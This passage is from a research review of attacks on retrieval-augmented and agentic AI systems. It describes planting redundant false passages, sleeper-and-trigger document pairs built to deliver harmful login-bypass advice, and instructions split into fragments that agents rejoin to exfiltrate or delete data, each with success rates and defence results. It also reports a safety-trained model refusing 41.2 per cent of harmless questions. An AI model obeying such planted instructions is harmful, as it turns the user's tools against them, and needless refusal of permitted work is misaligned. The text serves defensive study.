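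Independence is also unrealistic. Passages written for the same question tend to rank highly together or fail together, depending on how strong the honest competition is. Suppose each planted passage has a 0.6 chance of retrieval for half of the questions and no chance for the other half. The average is still 0.3, but the results change:

| Passages retrieved | Independent, 0.3 each | Half of questions at 0.6, half at 0 |
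|---|---|---|
| At least one | 83% | 49% |
| At least two | 47% | 46% |
| All five | 0.24% | 3.9% |

Clustering barely changes the chance that at least two of the five documents are delivered, but it makes delivery of all five 16 times as likely. Redundant support is still much easier to deliver than a payload that needs all five parts, though the model that assumes independence exaggerates the difference.

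### Evidence and commands

If the retriever returns only two of the five museum passages, they still support the wrong year. But an agent may be unable to act on half of an instruction to forward someone's mail, so an attacker who splits a command must get all the essential pieces into the prompt. The model must then join them and obey the result.

*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim between two passages. Neither passage states the answer, so the model has to infer it from both. The attack still relies on false evidence, but like a split payload, it needs both passages to be retrieved.

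Pereira and colleagues measured wrong answers to factual questions, so their results do not show how often an agent would obey a command assembled from fragments. The defences also differ, because separating instructions from data would not protect against the five museum passages.

### Why repeated support can persuade a model

Agreement between sources is useful evidence only if the sources are at least partly independent. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) states that independent evidence can accumulate, whereas correlated evidence adds less new information. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the museum opened in 1931, and one supporting report doubles the odds. Five independent reports multiply them by $2^5 = 32$, to 8 to 1 (89 per cent). Five rewordings of a single report should double them only once, to 1 to 2 (33 per cent). All five planted passages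 come from one attacker, so their agreement deserves no more weight than a single report.

Repetition often influences language models more than this. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers to yes-or-no questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, paraphrases of one document reversed the answer in 75.6 per cent of cases, compared with 63.7 per cent for distinct documents. Paraphrases also reversed more answers in the other three models, by 6 to 9 percentage points. With Llama 3.1 70B, distinct documents had more effect when there were only one or two, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

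The paraphrases may have had an advantage besides repetition, because a language model wrote them, while the distinct documents were extracts from web pages of varying quality. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) also notes that the questions concerned controversial claims with no agreed answer, so the result may not apply to a plain fact such as an opening year.

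A separate experiment, in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), isolated the effect of repetition more clearly. Models initially preferred information from a government source to conflicting information from social media. Showing the social media table twice reversed this preference, even though the second copy added no new source. Naming two social media sources above a single table did not, so the models seem to have responded to the repeated text rather than the number of sources.

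Conflicting evidence weakens the effect. When Naphade began with one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often. Llama 3.1 70B gave more weight to distinct documents than to paraphrases, but some smaller models still favoured paraphrases. Conflicting evidence may help explain why a clean copy of the database reduced the ASR, since genuine passages then had more chances to contradict the planted ones.

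### Could one passage do most of the work?

Pereira and colleagues conclude that their attack works through accumulated weak support rather than a single dominant passage. The regression cannot establish this, because one of the five passages supports the false answer more explicitly than the others, and a larger $k$ also makes that passage more likely to appear. To separate the two explanations, they would need to remove passages from prompts where the attack succeeded and check whether the wrong answer remained.

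Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, ran this kind of test on *PoisonedRAG*. With five planted passages per question, Llama 3 8B's answer contained the attacker's target for 96 of 100 HotpotQA questions. In all 96 cases, at least one of the passages could produce the target by itself. The same was true in 91 of 92 cases on Natural Questions.

The other passages may still have helped. With only one planted passage per question, the model gave the target answer for 60 HotpotQA questions. In the removal test, the researchers did not replace the deleted passages, so the remaining one competed with few or no legitimate passages. A planted passage can be enough to produce the target answer on its own but still need others to push contrary evidence out of the top-k.

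They also looked for answers that needed both one planted passage and some legitimate text. With Llama 3 8B, 27 of 311 attempts produced the target, but only seven of these clearly needed both, and a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama produced no such answers. The models rarely combined evidence in this test, but it did not use weak, mutually supporting passages like those of Pereira and colleagues.

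Planting more passages does not guarantee that the system will give the attacker's answer, even when nearly all of them reach the prompt. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested a graph-based system on two groups of questions. Increasing the planted passages from one to five raised the rate of attacker-chosen answers from 16.0 to 21.8 per cent in one group and from 10.7 to 26.7 per cent in the other. The passages were more effective at removing the correct value, which was missing from about 60 per cent of answers in both groups when five were planted.

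### Testing the claim of stealth

The evidence for stealth comes from a score that Pereira and colleagues designed themselves, the Document Poisoning Alignment Rate. It gives each sentence up to 100 points for signs of poisoning. Mentioning the false answer earns 45 points, and up to 35 more depend on how many key terms from the question appear beside it. Instructions, unsupported claims of authority and repeated keywords earn smaller amounts. A sentence that follows a suspicious one earns 20. The document's score is

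$$\Delta = 45\,\pi + 0.35\,\bar{P} + 0.20\,P_{\max}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of sentences with at least 70 points, $\bar{P}$ is the average sentence score and $P_{\max}$ is the highest. A document below 30 counts as normal, and one from 30 to 50 as suspicious.

Most text from the collaborative attack counted as normal, while far less from the direct attack did. The formula produces this difference partly because sentences that score nothing lower a passage's total. Suppose a passage contains a sentence that states the false answer and scores 80 points, followed by one that scores 20. With two other sentences that score nothing, the total is $11.25 + 8.75 + 16 = 36$, which is suspicious. With eight such sentences, it is $4.5 + 3.5 + 16 = 24$, which is normal, although a reader could see the false answer just as easily. The attack is designed to keep most of each passage harmless, so a low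 score partly confirms that the passages follow that design.

A defender also could not use the score as a filter, because calculating it requires both the correct answer and the attacker's false answer. The researchers chose its weights and used it to compare the two attacks. That comparison does not give a false-alarm rate for honest documents or show that the passages would escape a deployed detector.

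There is better evidence that planting several passages can hide an attack. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual gaps or spread among the retrieval scores of the passages in a prompt. On HotpotQA, two such detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks with one planted passage and none of 96 with five. A single planted passage's score stands out from the rest, but five can fill the top-k and leave no other passages for comparison. These passages stated the false answer openly, so they did not rely on subtle wording to escape detection.

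### Defences against repeated support

Zhang and colleagues propose isolating documents so that the model cannot connect the two halves of their false argument. This defense works less well against redundant passages, which the model does not need to connect. If a system answers from each passage separately and then combines the answers, five planted passages can count as five votes for the false claim.

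Dahal and Xiong tested a defence of this kind, adapted from RobustRAG. They used a language model to judge whether each answer endorsed the attacker's target, and counted only questions with a clear verdict. Endorsement rose from 38 to 71 per cent on HotpotQA and from 23 to 57 per cent on Natural Questions when the number of planted passages increased from one to five. An adapted version of TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and checks conflicts against the model's own knowledge, kept endorsement at about 10 per cent or lower with five planted passages. Its effect on answers to harmless questions is unclear, because the judge could not decide whether most of them were correct.

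Warnings in the prompt have had mixed results. In *Whose Facts Win?*, asking models to consider repetition and source credibility reduced their bias towards repeated text. In Dahal and Xiong's test with one planted passage, a more general warning about unreliable evidence raised endorsement of the false answer from 35 to 61 per cent on HotpotQA. The first warning may have worked better because it named the specific problem and the models were given labelled sources.

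Naphade recommends removing duplicates and deliberately retrieving opposing views. A duplicate filter can easily remove exact copies, but it could miss the five passages in Micro-Collaborative Poisoning because they support the same answer in different ways. Retrieving opposing views helps only if the knowledge base contains them. Pereira and colleagues suggest checking consistency across documents, estimating trust in each source and looking for coordinated support, but they tested none of these. With reliable provenance, a system could count all passages from one author as a single piece of evidence, though an attacker could still pass as five authors by opening five accounts.

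## Semantic Chameleon: two documents that must be retrieved together

The Semantic Chameleon attack plants two documents and succeeds only if one search returns both. In Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, by contrast, the five passages were interchangeable. *Semantic Chameleon* (Thornton, 2026) tested the attack on a collection of computer-security posts. Adding a word-matching score to the search blocked every pair, unless the attacker had also prepared for that score.

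### A sleeper and a trigger

Suppose an attacker wants a company's help desk to give dangerous advice to anyone who asks how to get past the login checks. A single planted article would have to meet two conflicting requirements: rank high for that question and stay out of the results for ordinary questions about passwords, where staff might notice it.

Thornton splits the attack between two documents, a sleeper and a trigger. The sleeper is 60 to 70 per cent ordinary material, and the rest is phrases that bring its embedding close to the trigger's. The trigger also opens with ordinary material, but its second half contains the harmful instructions. The attacker can add documents and knows the embedding model or a similar one, but cannot change the search or the language model.

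The three attack scenarios concern bypassing authentication, extracting data from databases and overriding a model's instructions. Each targets a question that Thornton calls malicious, so the harm depends on someone asking such a question. This is a narrower risk than a wrong answer to an everyday query.

### What the 38 per cent measures

The main test ran 50 attacks against 67,941 documents from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site. The system used dense retrieval and returned five documents.

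| Outcome | Attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one planted document retrieved | 36 | 72% |
| Both retrieved (co-retrieval) | 19 | 38% |
| Stealth: retrieved for under 30% of harmless questions | 31 | 62% |
| Co-retrieval and stealth together | 3 | 6% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for co-retrieval runs from 25.9 to 51.8 per cent. The paper gives the stealth rate for pure vector retrieval as 62 per cent in one place and 48 per cent in another, but the number of overall successes is three in both. Of the 19 pairs that reached the prompt together, 16 also appeared too often in response to harmless questions.

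The two documents seem to be retrieved together more often than chance would predict. Their separate retrieval rates must add up to 110 per cent (72 + 38), so if they were retrieved independently, the co-retrieval rate could be at most $0.55^2 \approx 30$ per cent. With only 50 attacks, the excess over 30 per cent could still be due to chance.

### What the models wrote

Co-retrieval only puts the documents in the prompt. To test how models respond to them, Thornton skipped the search and gave five models a prompt with both planted documents and five harmless ones, in 15 scenarios. An attack counted as successful if pattern matching and word overlap indicated that the answer contained usable instructions from the trigger. Thornton separately used GPT-4o-mini to classify whether each answer was unsafe. The study's code repository, *Corpus-Dependent RAG Poisoning* (Thornton, 2025), lists the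 success counts.

| Model | Successful attacks | Safety violations | Trigger's harmful wording found in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 7 of 15 (46.7%) | 33.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 86.7% | 12.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 15 (53.3%) | 86.7% | 14.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 15 (60.0%) | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| Llama 4 Instruct | 14 of 15 (93.3%) | 93.3% | 56.8% |

Llama 4's result is clearly different from the others, but the other four models differ from each other by at most two scenarios, which is too little to rank them. GPT-5.3 also ran at a higher randomness setting than the rest.

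The two measures of harm often give different results. The automatic test counted nine successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the judge found only one safety violation, so it accepted at least eight of the nine answers. Thornton explains that Claude acknowledged the retrieved content without giving usable instructions. If so, the automatic test overcounted, because success was defined as giving usable instructions. GPT-4o had the opposite pattern, with 13 violations and eight successful attacks.

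Multiplying 38 per cent by these success rates suggests that between 18 and 35 per cent of attacks would produce an answer counted as harmful. This estimate is rough because the retrieval and generation tests used different sets of attacks.

With the sleeper alone in the prompt, no model produced malicious output. Thornton takes this as confirmation that the attack depends on both documents, but it shows only that the trigger is necessary. Thornton did not test the trigger alone, even though it contains the harmful instructions. If the trigger can succeed by itself, the attack would not need both documents to be retrieved, even though the scoring requires it. The relevant rate would then be how often a search returns the trigger, which is somewhere between 38 and 72 per cent.

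### Close in meaning, different in wording

Thornton prepared the documents with gradient-guided optimisation, an automated search that uses the slope of a similarity score to choose word changes likely to raise it. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) had shown that such tuning can also work on questions from other domains. Fifty passages tuned on the Natural Questions dataset misled searches for more than 94 per cent of questions about financial documents or from online forums.

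Differently worded texts can have similar embeddings. The automated search exploits this by keeping any word that raises a document's similarity to the user's question, whether or not the question contains that word. A passage about restoring access to accounts after an outage might have an embedding close to that of a question about login checks without containing the word "login". Lexical retrieval scores documents only on shared words, so a document at the top of the dense ranking can be hundreds of places lower in the lexical one.

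### Combining the two rankings

A hybrid retriever combines dense and lexical scores. Engineers use it to improve ordinary searches because each method misses results the other finds. *Agentic Hybrid RAG for Evidence-Grounded Muon Collider Analysis* (2026) gives an example from physics, where BM25 cannot connect "beam-induced background" with "backgrounds from muon decays".

BM25 scores have no upper limit, so Thornton first rescaled both sets of scores for each query, setting the lowest to 0 and the highest to 1. The combined score of document $d$ for query $q$ is

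$$\text{score}(q,d) = \alpha\,\hat{v}(q,d) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{b}(q,d)$$

where $\hat{v}$ is the rescaled dense score, $\hat{b}$ is the rescaled BM25 score and $\alpha$ is the weight on the dense score. Suppose a planted document has the best dense score and the worst lexical one, while a genuine document scores 0.8 and 0.6. With $\alpha = 0.7$, the planted document gets 0.70 and the genuine one gets $0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74$. Under dense retrieval alone, the planted document would have won by 1 to 0.8.

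None of the 50 pairs had both documents in the top five at $\alpha = 0.7$, 0.5 or 0.3. Zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The published results for these settings are counts of pairs, so they don't show how often the trigger reached the top five without the sleeper.

Many search systems instead use reciprocal rank fusion, the freeCodeCamp design's rule of adding $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ for each list. Microsoft's *Relevance scoring in hybrid search using Reciprocal Rank Fusion (RRF)* describes its use in Azure AI Search, a commercial service. Compare a planted document that ranks 1st in the dense list and 400th in the lexical list with a genuine one that ranks 10th in both:

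$$\frac{1}{61} + \frac{1}{460} \approx 0.0186 \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{70} + \frac{1}{70} \approx 0.0286$$

The genuine document wins easily. It would still win if it ranked 47th in both lists.

This protection depends on the constant 60. With a constant of 5, the planted document would score about 0.169 and the genuine one 0.133, so the planted document would rank higher. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, chose 60 in a pilot study and found that the exact value made little difference to ordinary search quality. Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022), in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, disagreed, finding that the method was sensitive to its parameters and that a weighted sum was more accurate, though neither study involved an attacker.

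Thornton's result comes from the weighted sum, so it does not directly measure how much rank fusion would protect against the attack. A weighted sum takes into account how far a document leads the others in similarity, while rank fusion uses only its rank.

### An attacker who prepares for both rankings

Thornton then let the attacker adapt. Adding keywords to the planted documents failed in all 25 settings, which varied the density of the keywords and the hybrid weight. A second method tuned each document for embedding similarity and shared words at the same time, and its results were very different:

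| Weight on dense score ($\alpha$) | Pairs retrieved together | Pairs that were also stealthy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 25 of 25 | 5 (20%) |
| 0.5 | 25 of 25 | 9 (36%) |
| 0.3 | 25 of 25 | 11 (44%) |

Thornton concludes that hybrid retrieval still makes attacks significantly harder, reducing success from 38 per cent to between 20 and 44 per cent. But the 38 per cent is for co-retrieval alone, while the 20 to 44 per cent range also requires stealth. Measured the same way, co-retrieval rose from 38 to 100 per cent, and overall success rose from 6 per cent to between 20 and 44 per cent.

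That comparison is also unfair to the defence, because the adapted attack faced a sample of 2,000 documents instead of the full 67,941. The sample probably left out most of the genuine posts that had competed for the top five places. Without a test of the original attack on the same sample, it's unclear how much of the increase came from the better attack rather than the weaker competition.

Thornton recommends a dense weight of 0.5 or less, but the paper's figures give little support for going that low. A weight of 0.7 also blocked all 50 original pairs, and it let through the fewest stealthy pairs from the adapted attack. Thornton did not measure how any of these weights affects ordinary search quality.

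Other researchers have designed attacks for both kinds of ranking. *Confundo* (2026) trains a text generator to write text that scores well on both shared words and several embedding models. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) planted one fluent document per question and tested defences including hybrid retrieval. Without defences, the attack succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time on Natural Questions. Combining defences at the retrieval and answering stages reduced the success rate to 25.6 per cent but multiplied the delay by about six.

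### Why plain repetition still works

An attacker may not need any tuning. BM25 gives a document points for each query word it contains, with more points for rarer words. With the usual settings, which Thornton's code also uses, a word that occurs $f$ times in a document of average length earns its rarity weight multiplied by

$$\frac{2.5\,f}{f + 1.5}$$

In BM25, a query word that appears once in a document contributes a factor of 1. Ten occurrences contribute about 2.2, and no number of repeats can exceed 2.5. Three equally rare query words used once each contribute 3 in total, so covering the whole question raises the score more than repeating one keyword. BM25 also favours short documents. A short, natural passage that opens with the user's question therefore scores well, while a genuine answer may use different words from the question.

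Repeating the question in a passage also helped with dense retrieval in *PoisonedRAG*, so the same passage can rank near the top of both lists, and requiring the lists to agree then helps the attacker.

Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*. Their hybrid retriever used rank fusion, with the constant 60, to combine BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of representing texts as lists of numbers. One planted document containing the query reached the top ten for every query in SciFact, a collection of scientific papers, and for 88.9 per cent of queries in NFCorpus, a medical collection. They did not test whether a model would act on the planted document.

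An attacker who knew only part of a query could often get a planted document retrieved. For 162 long SciFact queries, Sung and colleagues planted five documents that each contained four randomly chosen query words, about 40 per cent of the useful ones. At least one of the five reached the top ten for 89.5 per cent of these queries.

These results conflict less with Thornton's failed keyword test than they first appear to. Thornton required two particular documents to reach the top five among tens of thousands of security posts, whereas Sung and colleagues required any one planted document to reach the top ten in collections of about 5,200 and 3,600.

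Sung and colleagues found that rejecting documents with nearly all the query's words removed those that repeated the full query. But it also lowered nDCG, a ranking-quality score between 0 and 1, from 0.267 to 0.134 on clean NFCorpus searches. NFCorpus queries have only about 2.5 useful words on average, so a good document can easily contain them all. On SciFact, where queries are longer, the score fell only from 0.465 to 0.440.

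### The same attack on an encyclopedia

Thornton repeated the original attack on Wikipedia articles from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. In 25 trials on a sample of 2,000 articles, both documents reached the prompt every time, with or without hybrid retrieval. They also appeared for 92 to 100 per cent of the harmless questions on average, so all 25 attacks failed the stealth test and Thornton reports a success rate of 0 per cent.

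The planted documents reached the model every time, so the operator is protected only if someone notices them and acts, although Thornton describes the corpus as the defence here. Security terms are rare in a general encyclopedia, so few genuine articles compete with the planted documents in either ranking. The hybrid retriever's success on Security Stack Exchange therefore probably owed much to the thousands of genuine posts with the same vocabulary.

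Detection also depended on the corpus. A check for unusual words had an F1 score of 0.400 on FEVER but only 0.010 on Security Stack Exchange, where words such as "bypass" are normal. The best detector looked for documents that searches returned mainly for sensitive questions. When Thornton set it to flag one harmless case in 10,000, it caught 66.7 per cent of the planted documents on FEVER and 16.7 per cent on Security Stack Exchange.

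In a smaller test, Thornton used 156,777 documents from a network-security company. In all three scenarios, attacks tuned for other collections failed, while attacks tuned with the company's own embedding model ranked first or second. The failed attacks were built for different documents and a different embedding model, so this test cannot separate the effects of the two.

Thornton is an independent researcher and the study's only author. According to the repository, the March 2026 version is a submission to AISec, a workshop on AI and security, and working attack implementations have been left out. Another team would have to rebuild the planted documents to check the 38 per cent figure.

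## Divide and Inject: an instruction rebuilt from fragments

Divide and Inject is an attack in which an AI agent reads incomplete pieces of a malicious instruction, joins them and carries out the result. Because each piece is incomplete, a filter that checks them one at a time has less to detect than in Semantic Chameleon, where one of the two planted documents contained the harmful instructions in full. *Divide and Inject* (Lee, Wei and colleagues, September 2026) tested the attack on agents that handle email, code repositories and workplace chat.

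### Two fragments and a cue

The planted text has three parts. Two are fragments, each with some of the information the instruction needs. For example, one might describe an action and the other its target. The third is a reconstruction cue, a request to find the fragments, combine them and act on the result. The cue does not mention the action, target, tool or data involved.

The researchers placed the fragments inside a long, harmless text, which they call filler. They then used an automated search to reword the fragments and the cue, based on records of how the target agent had responded to earlier versions. They named the method AdaLCPI, short for adaptive long-context prompt injection.

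Suppose Ben asks his assistant to summarise a long email thread that includes a message from an attacker. The assistant reads both fragments and the cue, works out that together they ask for a confidential report, and sends it to the attacker. Ben's request was harmless, and the attacker had no access to the assistant's standing instructions, model or tools.

### Results on seven models

Each of the three environments (Email, GitHub and Slack) had three ordinary tasks. For each task, the researchers set the attacker nine aims: three kinds of data theft, three of reputational damage and three of data deletion. This gave 27 pairs of task and aim per environment, or 81 per model. An attack counted as successful only if the agent's tool calls and the final state of the environment showed that the attack had achieved its aim.

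The main comparison used the same search to improve a complete instruction, without filler. The table also includes TAP, an older automated attack that uses a different search, and fragments that were not adapted to the target.

| Model | Complete instruction, same search | TAP | Fragments, not adapted | Fragments, adapted, 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56.8% | 66.7% | 2.5% | 58.0% |
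| GPT-5.1 | 46.9% | 17.3% | 3.7% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.2% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.6% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 9.9% | 1.2% | 4.9% | 71.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 54.3% | 84.0% | 3.7% | 61.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 91.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 23.5% | 3.7% | 7.4% | 72.8% |
| Average | 32.8% | 26.3% | 5.1% | 61.4% |

Adapted fragments beat the complete instruction on all seven models, but the margin on GPT-4.1 was one pair out of 81. TAP did better than the fragments on GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-14B, so splitting the instruction is not always the attacker's best choice.

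The results for Qwen-3.6-27B are more worrying for anyone who tests agents, because a safety test that used only complete instructions would have made the model look much safer than it is. It resisted complete instructions better than every other model except GPT-5.6-Luna, but fragments succeeded in 71.6 per cent of pairs.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, found that greater capability did not by itself make agents more robust to indirect prompt injection.

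Fragments succeeded more often than complete instructions, by 38 percentage points in Email and 39 in Slack, but by only 8.5 in GitHub, where complete instructions already succeeded about half the time. The agents finished the user's own task in 49.4 per cent of pairs during the fragment attack, so a completed task does not show that the agent did nothing else.

### The effect of the surrounding text

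The adapted fragments differed from the complete instruction both in being incomplete and in having filler around them. To separate these effects, Lee and colleagues tested complete and incomplete instructions with and without filler, and ran a new search for each of the four combinations. They used the four models on which fragments had gained the most: GPT-5.1, Qwen-3.6-27B, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Gemma-4-31B.

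| Average ASR | No filler | 8,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Complete instruction | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Fragments and cue | 0.0% | 75.3% |

Filler slightly reduced the success of complete instructions but raised that of fragments from nothing to three quarters. The combined effect is

$$(75.3 - 0.0) - (25.3 - 29.3) = 79.3$$

percentage points. Neither splitting the instruction nor lengthening the text would have helped the attacker alone. The 75.3 per cent figure is too high as an estimate for models in general, because the researchers chose the four models with the largest gains.

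The test shows that the filler matters, but not why. With only 2,000 tokens of filler, or roughly 1,500 English words, fragments succeeded on these four models in about 70 per cent of pairs, so the attack did not depend on a very long prompt weakening the effect of safety training. Across all seven models, the average success rate rose from 54.1 per cent with 2,000 tokens to 61.4 per cent with 8,000, and was 60.8 per cent with 16,000. Most of the gain therefore came from having some ordinary text between the pieces. Two fragments and a cue with nothing around them may look like an attack, though the researchers did not test this.

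To test whether the cue could succeed by itself, they took attacks that had worked, replaced one or both fragments with neutral text of the same length, and ran each version three times. With both fragments replaced, the cue never succeeded. With one fragment left, the success rate ranged from 0 to 29.3 per cent, depending on the model and the environment. The highest rate came from Gemma-4-31B in Email, with only the second fragment left.

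This is the kind of removal test that Semantic Chameleon lacked, and it mostly supports the claim that the agents combined the pieces. It also shows that some of the "incomplete" fragments contained enough for the agents to guess the rest. A filter would have a better chance of catching those fragments individually.

### Harm that a model infers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but a request that a model has to infer can get past that training. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 15 models with 100 harmful requests. The researchers placed each request in the prompt, either whole or divided into fragments, and asked the model in neutral words to describe the procedure the facts implied. In longer versions, they scattered the fragments through old books.

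The table gives the average share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful request.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two complementary fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three fragments that build on each other | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

An automated judge counted a response as unsafe only if it earned the top score for fulfilling the request, so it counted some partly harmful answers as safe.

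Losing track of the fragments does not explain the models' failures. When Fu and colleagues divided harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed them correctly in 95 to 100 per cent of cases. With four fragments in 64,000 tokens of text, it reconstructed every harmless request but avoided fulfilling only 40 per cent of the harmful ones. The model combined scattered facts well in both cases, an ability that makes it useful for research, but it often didn't refuse the harmful requests.

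At 64,000 tokens, the share of safe responses from GPT-oss-120b rose from 12 per cent at low reasoning effort to 63 per cent at high effort. The written reasoning of the smaller GPT-oss-20b suggests that one reason was better recognition of harm. It combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful in 72.7 per cent of responses at low effort and 13.0 per cent at high effort. The researchers caution that better recognition may not be the only reason for the improvement.

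Splitting a request without added text worked in Fu and colleagues' study but failed every time in *Divide and Inject*. GPT-5.1, which was tested in both, fulfilled 23 per cent of harmful requests split into two fragments in the first study, but as an agent in the second it carried out none of the attacker's instructions. The most likely reason is where the request to combine the fragments came from. Fu and colleagues put it in the user's question, which a model has good reason to follow. In *Divide and Inject*, it came from retrieved text, and the model also had to use a tool rather than just write an answer. The 5.1 per cent success rate for unadapted fragments, which follow Fu and colleagues' method, fits this explanation.

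Training models to refuse more often also makes them reject many harmless questions, at least in small models. Fu and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model and two versions with additional safety training. The better version, trained with SafePATH, avoided fulfilling 82.3 per cent of the split requests, compared with 34.2 per cent for the original. But it also refused 41.2 per cent of harmless test questions, up from 1.6 per cent.

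### Fragments in separate tool outputs

In the main test, both fragments were in the same piece of retrieved content. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies indirect prompt injections, uses "multi-payload" only for attacks whose complementary parts are in several inputs. By that definition, most of the results above come from single-input attacks, and a filter that scanned the whole input would process every part of the attack.

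Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second test, in which the agent received the fragments in separate tool outputs. The table compares the results at the longest setting, with 16,000 tokens of filler in total.

| Model | Same content | Separate tool outputs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 66.7% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 49.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 72.8% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 63.0% | 96.3% |
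| Gemma-4-31B | 87.7% | 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 71.6% | 51.9% |
| Average | 60.8% | 47.6% |

Separating the fragments almost eliminated the attack on Qwen-3.6-27B, but GPT-5.1 and Ministral-3-14B became more vulnerable. In the second test, the researchers also repeated each fragment three times and added a short passage to the first output that encouraged the agent to remember related information. Either change could have raised the success rate on those two models, so the result doesn't show that distance between the fragments helps the attacker. To measure the effect of separation alone, the researchers would need to add the same repetition and priming to the single-content version.

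An agent can join pieces from different sources during one task, as six of the seven models did at least occasionally. An attacker would need to control at least two of the sources the agent reads, which is easy in a mailbox and harder in a code repository that reviewers watch.

### What the attacker has to know

The search needs an agent to test against, but it does not need access to the model's internals. For each task-objective pair, the researchers ran the agent up to 129 times and recorded its tool calls, the details of those calls and the final state of the environment. Someone attacking a company's private assistant normally sees none of these records, and 129 strange emails might attract attention. A realistic attacker would have to build a copy of the assistant and hope that the finished text also worked on the original.

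The search stopped at its first success. A high ASR therefore means that the search usually found a text that worked, which is different from the chance that the text works again. Suppose a method produced texts that each had only a 2 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in 129 runs would be

$$1 - 0.98^{129} \approx 0.93$$

This extreme case probably exaggerates the problem. Repeated searches on four models gave similar averages, and the comparison with complete instructions is fair because both attacks had the same search budget. But 61.4 per cent is not the probability that one planted email will succeed.

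The agents also read the planted content through tools, so the study did not test whether a similarity search would pick the right pieces out of a large knowledge base. In a RAG system, getting the pieces retrieved together is a further obstacle, and chunking can make that harder.

### Chunking can separate the pieces

Early attacks on RAG systems had to survive document splitting. *Neural Exec* (Pasquini, Strohmeier and Troncoso, 2024) describes an injection as a payload plus an execution trigger, a string that leads the model to treat the payload as an instruction. Handwritten triggers at the time often began with line breaks and rows of symbols to set the payload apart from the surrounding text. Many chunkers, the programs that split documents, cut at line breaks where possible. Such a cut could separate the trigger from the payload, and neither would be likely to work alone.

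Even a chunker that ignores line breaks can disable a payload by chance. Suppose the trigger and payload together take up 50 tokens, and the system cuts every 500 tokens. The probability that a cut falls inside the planted text is

$$\frac{49}{500} \approx 0.10$$

Many systems overlap neighbouring chunks to avoid cutting sentences in half. An overlap of 50 tokens would also keep this planted text whole in at least one chunk, removing the accidental protection.

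Pasquini and colleagues used an automated search to produce triggers that survived both chunking and the selection of relevant passages. One example was 20 tokens long. They reported an attack success rate of about 95 per cent on Llama 3, an open model whose internals they could use in the search. Their attacker controlled one input, and the payload still had to arrive in one piece.

Divide and Inject no longer needs the instruction to arrive whole, but all the necessary pieces must still arrive. Suppose a RAG system cuts a planted document of 8,000 tokens into 16 chunks, and the two fragments and the cue end up in three different chunks. If the system retrieves five of the 16 at random, it returns all three with probability

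$$\frac{5 \times 4 \times 3}{16 \times 15 \times 14} \approx 0.018$$

A complete instruction in one chunk would have a 5 in 16 chance of being retrieved, about 31 per cent. Real searches do not choose at random, and an attacker could word each piece to match the expected question, but other documents would also compete for the five places. The long filler that helped the attack in Lee and colleagues' tests is therefore a handicap when a system searches by chunk.

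An agent can remove that handicap if it uses the search only to find a document and then opens the whole file, because one retrieved chunk is then enough to bring in the rest. Returning only the relevant chunks from an untrusted document would limit this, though the agent would sometimes miss context it needs.

### Instructions scattered through security logs

Security logs suit a split attack because outsiders write part of them. A server may record the username someone typed at a failed login or the command an intruder ran. Companies increasingly use language models to summarise these logs and decide which alerts deserve attention, so the model reads the attacker's words as part of its evidence.

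*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three commercial models with 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were malicious. The attacks tried to hide activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take control of the model's output, and on average 83.4 per cent succeeded. A variant called Context Stitching, which divides a payload among several log entries, succeeded 76.4 per cent of the time. If the two figures cover comparable attacks, splitting the payload lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points. It also got the payload past stateless filters, which check each entry separately.

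Karanjai and colleagues then combined input filters, a more carefully worded prompt and checks on the output. Together, these reduced attack success by 90.4 per cent, leaving 8.4 per cent of attacks successful. That may be too high for logs, where an attacker can make a new attempt with just another failed login. If attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success in 20 would be $1 - 0.916^{20} \approx 0.83$.

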